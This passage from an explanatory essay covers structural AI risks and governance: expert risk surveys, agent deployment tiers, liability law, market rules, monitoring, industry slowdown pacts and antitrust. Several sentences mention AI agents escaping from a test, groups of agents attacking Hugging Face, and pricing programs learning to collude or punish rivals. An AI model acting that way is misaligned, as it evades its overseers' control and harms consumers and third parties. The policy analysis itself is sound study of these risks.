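The arguments have some steps in common, and the evidence is much better for the early ones.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hand decisions to software | Observed | Petrol stations, airlines and landlords use it to set prices |
| Developers take risks because of competition | Modelled, with some real cases | Race models, and Uber's disabled brake |
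| Agents with harmful traits spread faster than others | Modelled | Simple growth calculations that leave out most human choices |
| Workers' share of income collapses | Conjecture | The American share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century |
| States neglect citizens they don't need | Conjecture for AI | Some oil states fit, and Norway doesn't |
| Automated companies trade without needing human customers | Conjecture | Critch's story |
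| People can't reverse the change | Conjecture | No real case |

A sceptic might multiply the probabilities of the uncertain steps. If a story needs four steps and each has an even chance, the story has about a 6 per cent chance of coming true. Critch could reply that a robust process doesn't need any particular story to come true. With ten independent routes to the same end, each with a 6 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 50 per cent. But real routes would share steps, so the true figure would be lower. If workers keep most of their income, for example, several routes are blocked at once.

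### What 272 experts expected

The main evidence for the conjectural steps is expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists staff from the Korean and British AI safety institutes among the experts.

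The experts considered 24 risks but rated the severity of only those they knew well. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as usual, and then assuming that both would take practical, affordable precautions.

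"Competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophic harm if nothing changed and 7 per cent with precautions. That was one of the largest falls of any risk, so they seem to think precautions would help a lot, though the fall may be large partly because the starting figure was high.

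"Multi-agent risks", the study's closest category to structural risk, were not among the five most severe. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from them at between 5 and 10 per cent if precautions are taken. They were more worried about the concentration of power, where precautions lowered the estimated chance of a catastrophe only from 18 to 11 per cent. One expert attributed this to "self-reinforcing dynamics that are difficult to reverse", which is close to what Kulveit and his co-authors fear.

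These numbers deserve caution for several reasons. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than the best forecasters do. People who worry about AI may also have been keener to take part. An average can hide wide disagreement. For example, competitive dynamics would average 16.6 per cent if nine experts in ten said 10 per cent and the rest said 76. Because the researchers didn't define the precautions, each expert may have imagined different ones.

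The definition of a catastrophe is a bigger problem, because it includes harm that doesn't last. A catastrophe can be more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, and the United States recovered. An outage that cost about 19 times Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage would also qualify, even if every computer was working again within a month.

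The five-year horizon has the opposite effect because it leaves out slow harm. An expert could accept the whole argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* and still give a low rating if she expected people to lose most of their influence after 2030.

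## Who can reduce a risk that no single company causes?

The 272 experts thought that practical precautions would more than halve the chance of a catastrophe from competition among developers, but somebody must have the power to take them. With AI agents, who has that power depends largely on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues, who wrote their report at Australia's Gradient Institute, sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents:

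- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations' agents share an environment, and all the owners accept the same rules. The owners may negotiate these rules, or a platform may set them.
- In open environments, agents meet without any common authority, so an owner can trust only what it can verify.

A company can move from one tier to another without noticing. If it builds a service agent for human customers and one of them sends an AI assistant instead, the company's agent is dealing with an agent that the company doesn't control.

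### One purchasing agent in three settings

Suppose a furniture factory uses an AI agent to buy brackets. At first it takes requests only from the factory's own stock-control agent. The stock agent writes "we need more brackets soon", and the purchasing agent orders the wrong size. The factory can prevent this by making the stock agent fill in a form with the size, quantity and date, and by having the purchasing agent stop if a field is empty. Reid and his co-authors rate such forms among the most useful controls. The factory's managers can also read every message, check orders with a different model, and cancel a mistaken order before it goes out.

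The factory then joins an online marketplace where suppliers have agents too. (Walmart already negotiates with some suppliers through AI agents, although the suppliers still use people.) A form still helps, but one agent may use "deadline" to mean the day the brackets leave the warehouse, while the other uses it to mean the day they arrive. The factory can't read the supplier's logs, and it can't cancel a binding order on its own.

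Finally, the agent finds a cheaper seller on the open internet. The factory doesn't know who owns the seller's agent or whether that agent will exist tomorrow. The table applies the three tiers to this example.

| What the factory might want to do | Inside the factory | On the marketplace | On the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit its own agent's spending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fix the format of messages | Yes | If the rules set one | Only if the seller agrees |
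| Know which model the other agent uses | Yes | If the rules require disclosure | No reliable way |
| Undo an order | Yes | Through the supplier or a disputes procedure | Rarely |
| Trace a mistake through both agents' logs | Yes | If the marketplace keeps shared logs | No |
| Stop all the agents | Yes | The marketplace can | Nobody can |

Only the spending limit is entirely under the factory's control, and it does little against a harm caused by many buyers. Suppose 100 factories each buy 10 boxes of brackets a week, and suppliers can make 1,100. A rumour of a shortage leads every agent to order 20 boxes, so orders total 2,000 and the shortage becomes real. If one factory had kept to 10, the total would still have been 1,990. The marketplace could prevent the shortage by limiting each buyer to 11 boxes that week, but no one could impose that limit on the open internet.

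Companies have some time to write such rules. Reid and his co-authors consulted Australian businesses in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected agents to one another, and that most agents dealing with outsiders had narrow tasks and strict limits.

### Testing models one at a time

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties in this area on developers. A company whose general-purpose model poses a systemic risk must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties bind every such developer that sells in the EU, so a careful company is at less of a disadvantage to its rivals when it meets them. This reduces the pressure to race, though the Act doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI.

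Tests of one model miss much of what happens between agents. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues repeatedly paired AI agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name. The whole population settled on a shared name. Sometimes it strongly preferred one name even though no agent showed that preference when tested alone.

Regulators could require tests of groups of agents, but these are much harder to run than tests of a single agent. If each agent can behave in five ways, ten agents have almost 10 million combinations (5¹⁰). Reid and colleagues add that the agents adapt to one another, and that runs that start the same way can end differently. A developer also can't test its model against one that a rival hasn't released yet.

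The duty to report incidents may reduce structural risk more than the duty to test does. If four developers each report a breach to the same office, an official can notice that all four hired the same contractor.

### Suing one company among many

To win a lawsuit, an injured person normally has to show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is a legal form of the one-actor test. The more structural a harm is, the harder it is to find a defendant whose conduct meets that test.

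Suppose a hospital's booking system fails when it receives more than 500 requests a second, and ten companies' AI agents send it 100 a second per company. The total is 1,000, and it would still be 900 if one company's agents sent none. Each company can truthfully tell a judge that the system would have failed anyway.

Courts have long made exceptions. If two careless people each start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed, American courts generally hold both people liable. In 1980, California's supreme court went further in a case about DES, a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. Many of the daughters couldn't tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them recover damages from each maker in proportion to its share of the market.

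A similar rule would give the ten companies a reason to change. If each paid in proportion to the requests it sent, a company that halved its requests would cut its share of the damages from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent, even though the system would still fail. But these exceptions usually apply only when each defendant did something wrong, and two petrol stations whose programs match each other's prices may have done nothing a court would call careless.

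A race can also lower the standard of care, because a company may defend itself by pointing out that its rivals do no better. Judges can reject this defense. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for not equipping them with working radios, which would have warned of a storm. Few tugboats had such radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to take a precaution.

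AI makes it harder to establish who did what. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they aren't legal persons, and the user can say the request was innocent. Mukherjee and Chang warn of an "accountability chasm" when many agents are involved. They propose that courts map how the people, companies and AI systems affected one another, and use the agents' observable behaviour as evidence of what people intended, foresaw and guarded against.

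That could help when the chain of events is hard to trace. It would help less in the case of the ten companies and the hospital, where everyone knows who sent the requests but no company's share was decisive. Damages also come too late for a catastrophe that bankrupts the defendants, and they are poorly suited to a gradual loss of political influence, which has no price.

### Names and records for agents

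Many of these remedies depend on knowing whose agent did what. Reid and colleagues classify identity systems and shared logs as foundational controls, meaning that other controls can't work without them. A marketplace can't enforce a ban on a cheating agent if the agent can return under another name, and a court can't divide damages in proportion to the number of requests if nobody counted them.

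An identity system would also make honesty profitable more often in the earlier example of trading agents, because an agent that cheated could no longer escape its record by starting again under a new identity.

An investigator can trace an order through several companies only if every one of them kept a usable log. If five companies handle an order, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping such a log, the investigator has about a 33 per cent chance of following the order all the way through. A marketplace could raise that figure considerably by requiring every member to keep logs in the same format.

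Logs can also do harm if competitors can read them. Suppliers could use a full record of each other's offers and costs to keep prices high, and RealPage was taken to court over its use of landlords' confidential data. A neutral body should therefore hold the records and open them only for an investigation. Even then, identity and logs would not stop two programs that have learned not to undercut each other, even if both were accurately identified and fully logged.

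### Changing the rules of the market

Whoever runs a marketplace can change its users' incentives. In the restaurant example, 20 assistants booked all 1,000 tables in town because cancelling was free. If the booking site kept a $5 deposit for each cancelled table, an assistant that booked at all 50 restaurants and used one table would cost its owner $245. Almost every owner would tell their assistant to stop, and nobody would have to retrain a model.

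Market rules could also make prices more competitive. In the earlier example, two shops kept their price at 20 because each had software that matched any cut within five minutes. If the marketplace let each shop change its price only once a day, a shop that cut to 19 would earn 900 on the first day instead of 500. If its rival then matched the new price, both would earn 450 a day, and the first shop would take eight days to lose the extra 400. But if the rival responded by charging 10, as a program that has learned to punish price cuts might, the gain would be gone after one day. Slower pricing would therefore help much less against punishment than against simple matching.

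Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed designing whole markets for agents in this way. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues call a market in which agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy", and ask how easily trouble there could spread to the human economy. They warn, as Baronchelli notes, that on the present course such a market will emerge by accident. One of their ideas is an auction in which every user's agent starts with the same budget, so that rich users can't use their wealth to outbid the rest.

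Their later paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), gives another reason to regulate the market as well as the models. General intelligence might first appear in a group of agents with different skills that buy services from one another. In that case, no single model would be powerful enough to raise concern in testing. The paper recommends markets that are partly closed off from the rest of the economy and have built-in audits, reputation systems and human oversight.

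Equal budgets wouldn't make the agents equally good at bargaining. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees. Baronchelli reports that employees with a stronger model got better prices. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Employees with the weaker model rated their deals as almost equally fair, so they would have had no reason to complain.

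The larger weakness is that a market's rules apply only to those who trade in it. If ten of the 50 restaurants left the booking site to avoid the deposit, assistants could still hoard the 200 tables at those ten. Rules about restaurant bookings or bracket orders also wouldn't affect a race between developers.

### Watching the whole system

Some faults are obvious to anyone who looks at the whole market. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that each set a price based on the other's, and the price of an out-of-print book about flies rose to about $23.7 million. This wasn't a structural harm, because either seller could have stopped it, but neither was monitoring the prices. Amazon could have held back any price that rose more than tenfold until a person had checked it.

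Reducing slow harms requires someone who collects data from many companies and has the authority to act on it. A platform has the data but may have little motive to act. If it takes 10 per cent of each sale, it earns more when its sellers' prices rise, provided that sales don't fall much. A public regulator has a better motive but often lacks resources and competence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think this tends to be the biggest obstacle to changing incentives within a country.

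Companies also have little reason to report their failures, and Reid and colleagues note that subtler failures seldom reach public databases. Aviation has partly solved this problem. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and the reports reveal problems that no single airline would recognise. AI companies might report more near misses if they had similar protection.

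Monitoring can't replace an agreement on what to do. A regulator might measure exactly how fast developers are cutting their testing time and still have no power to slow them down.

### Slowing down together

Developers could also make collective rules for themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that this requires a sufficiently common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring those lines, and the political means to punish violations credibly. They add that meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee success. Three initiatives in 2026 met some of the conditions.

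More than 1,100 people signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signatories argued that developers may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation much as the two-company table does. The signatories asked only that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, which is a step before agreeing to do so.

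Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He wants each leading developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators can check how it trains its models and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks similarly. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei proposes slowing development rather than halting it, and he thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

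Later that month, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

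| Condition | July letter | Amodei's plan | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definition of the problem | AI research that speeds up beyond human control | The same, plus groups of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face | Models that are dangerous or that enter systems they shouldn't |
| Agreed lines | None | Speed limits proposed but not set | Minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 |
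| Monitoring | A request to develop the tools | Evaluators inside each company | An auditor that each company chooses |
| Penalties | None | Would need a law | None |

The accord does least to slow the race, because it concerns each company's own controls. A developer could comply with every clause and still release models as fast as its rivals. The controls might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, though.

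By December, the signatories had set deadlines but had few results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed on 3 December to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee by the end of January. The accord names no common auditor and no standard method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company that picks its own auditor may pick a lenient one, but if all six hire the same firm, one mistake could affect them all, as happened with Irregular's test environments.

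In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun the monitoring in his plan by working with embedded evaluators. He outlined a law that would make such evaluators compulsory, require risk assessments and audits, and set speed limits to keep AI from taking over the development of its own successors. OpenAI had also agreed to admit evaluators. In early December, the blogger Zvi welcomed the evaluators in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but wrote that neither company was giving them the full access of an employee, since both had trade secrets to protect. He also doubted that the law could define risk reports well enough to stop an unwilling company from treating them as a formality.

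AI developers don't even fully agree on what the problem is. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers won't buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. His chief AI scientist, however, had signed a letter that blames competition. Zuckerberg's argument works for faults that customers can see, but not for harm to people who never bought the product.

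The conditions are hardest to meet between countries. No Chinese company signed the accord, and no authority above the American and Chinese governments can punish a violation. The two governments have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could prevent a misunderstanding but doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei wants cooperation on safety while America keeps its controls on chip exports. The Chinese government may see this as an attempt to make America's advantage permanent, which is how the Soviet government saw the Baruch Plan.

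### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. The Sherman Act restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, and a promise to release fewer or weaker models can look like one. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that existing exemptions, such as a statute on joint research, would only partly protect developers.

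Whether the agreement is legal depends largely on how a court would classify it. Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal *per se*, which means judges condemn them without asking whether they did any good. Judges assess most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. An article in Lawfare proposes that the American authorities announce that they will assess good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

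The rule of reason might not protect an agreement on speed. In 1978, a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider this defence, holding that the rule of reason is about an agreement's effect on competition and doesn't let rivals argue that competition itself is dangerous. The July letter makes a similar argument about competition in AI.

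Antitrust officials and lawyers disagree about whether developers need an exemption. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for one, and said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law doesn't forbid genuine work on safety.

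They may be talking about different kinds of cooperation. The authorities' 2014 joint statement allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. A developer could probably use it as a model for telling rivals how its agents escaped from a test. But according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Such agreements would do the most to curb a race. By early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for an exemption broad enough to cover a joint slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

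The suspicion has some basis. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with similar commercial interests shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Rivals can also agree to be less careful. The European Commission fined several carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to make exhausts cleaner than the law required, after they had worked together on the technology. An exemption for AI should therefore not cover an agreement to stop at the legal minimum on safety.

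Developers could slow down without an exemption in two ways. A law could set the same limit for all of them, and obeying it wouldn't count as an agreement between rivals. Or each developer could watch the others and hold back only as long as they hold back too. One leading developer has said it expects to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably do the same, according to a separate article in Lawfare.

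That resembles what Calvano's pricing programs learned to do. The gap in the law that lets software keep prices high without an agreement might also let developers keep to a safer speed. Like the pricing programs' coordination, theirs would weaken as competitors are added. Each developer would also need a reliable view of its rivals' work, which embedded evaluators could provide if they published what they found. Some legal risk remains, since officials may treat a public offer aimed at rivals as an invitation to collude.

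### One authority or several?

Most of these remedies give somebody new powers, so Patel's fear that a government would abuse them applies here too. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he argues that the usual terms for AI risks are too vague to put into law. A government official could decide that a model that criticises the government's tariffs is "manipulative". The government can already pressure a developer through power-plant permits, contracts and antitrust enforcement.

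Patel's objection is stronger against remedies that give officials more discretion. An official would have to decide what counts as unsafe under a rule that developers must not advance at an unsafe pace, but would have little to interpret in a rule that limits price changes to one a day. An antitrust exemption could also be abused if an official were free to grant it to cooperative companies and withdraw it from critics.

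The political philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people could escape disorder only by submitting to a single sovereign. Bariach and Law use his idea to explain why agents need more than good individual behaviour. Baronchelli also begins with Hobbes but prefers several institutions with different powers. Without them, he expects that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, and that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms. He judges any arrangement by whether a person harmed by many agents at once can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm.

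Financial markets faced a similar problem in the Flash Crash. Exchanges, regulators and a criminal court each dealt with a different part of it, and none of them had the powers to deal with all of it. The response worked partly because the law already assigned responsibility for each task, which it mostly doesn't do for AI agents.

Authority over a race between developers is harder to divide, because a limit on speed has to bind all of them. If each could choose its own regulator, the most lenient regulator would attract the most developers. But the body that sets the limit doesn't have to enforce it. A legislature could set it, embedded evaluators could report violations, and a court could hear appeals. An official who wanted to punish a developer for refusing to help with surveillance would then need evidence from the evaluators and a judge's agreement. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon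 suggests that judges offer some protection, but not reliably, since two courts reached opposite results.
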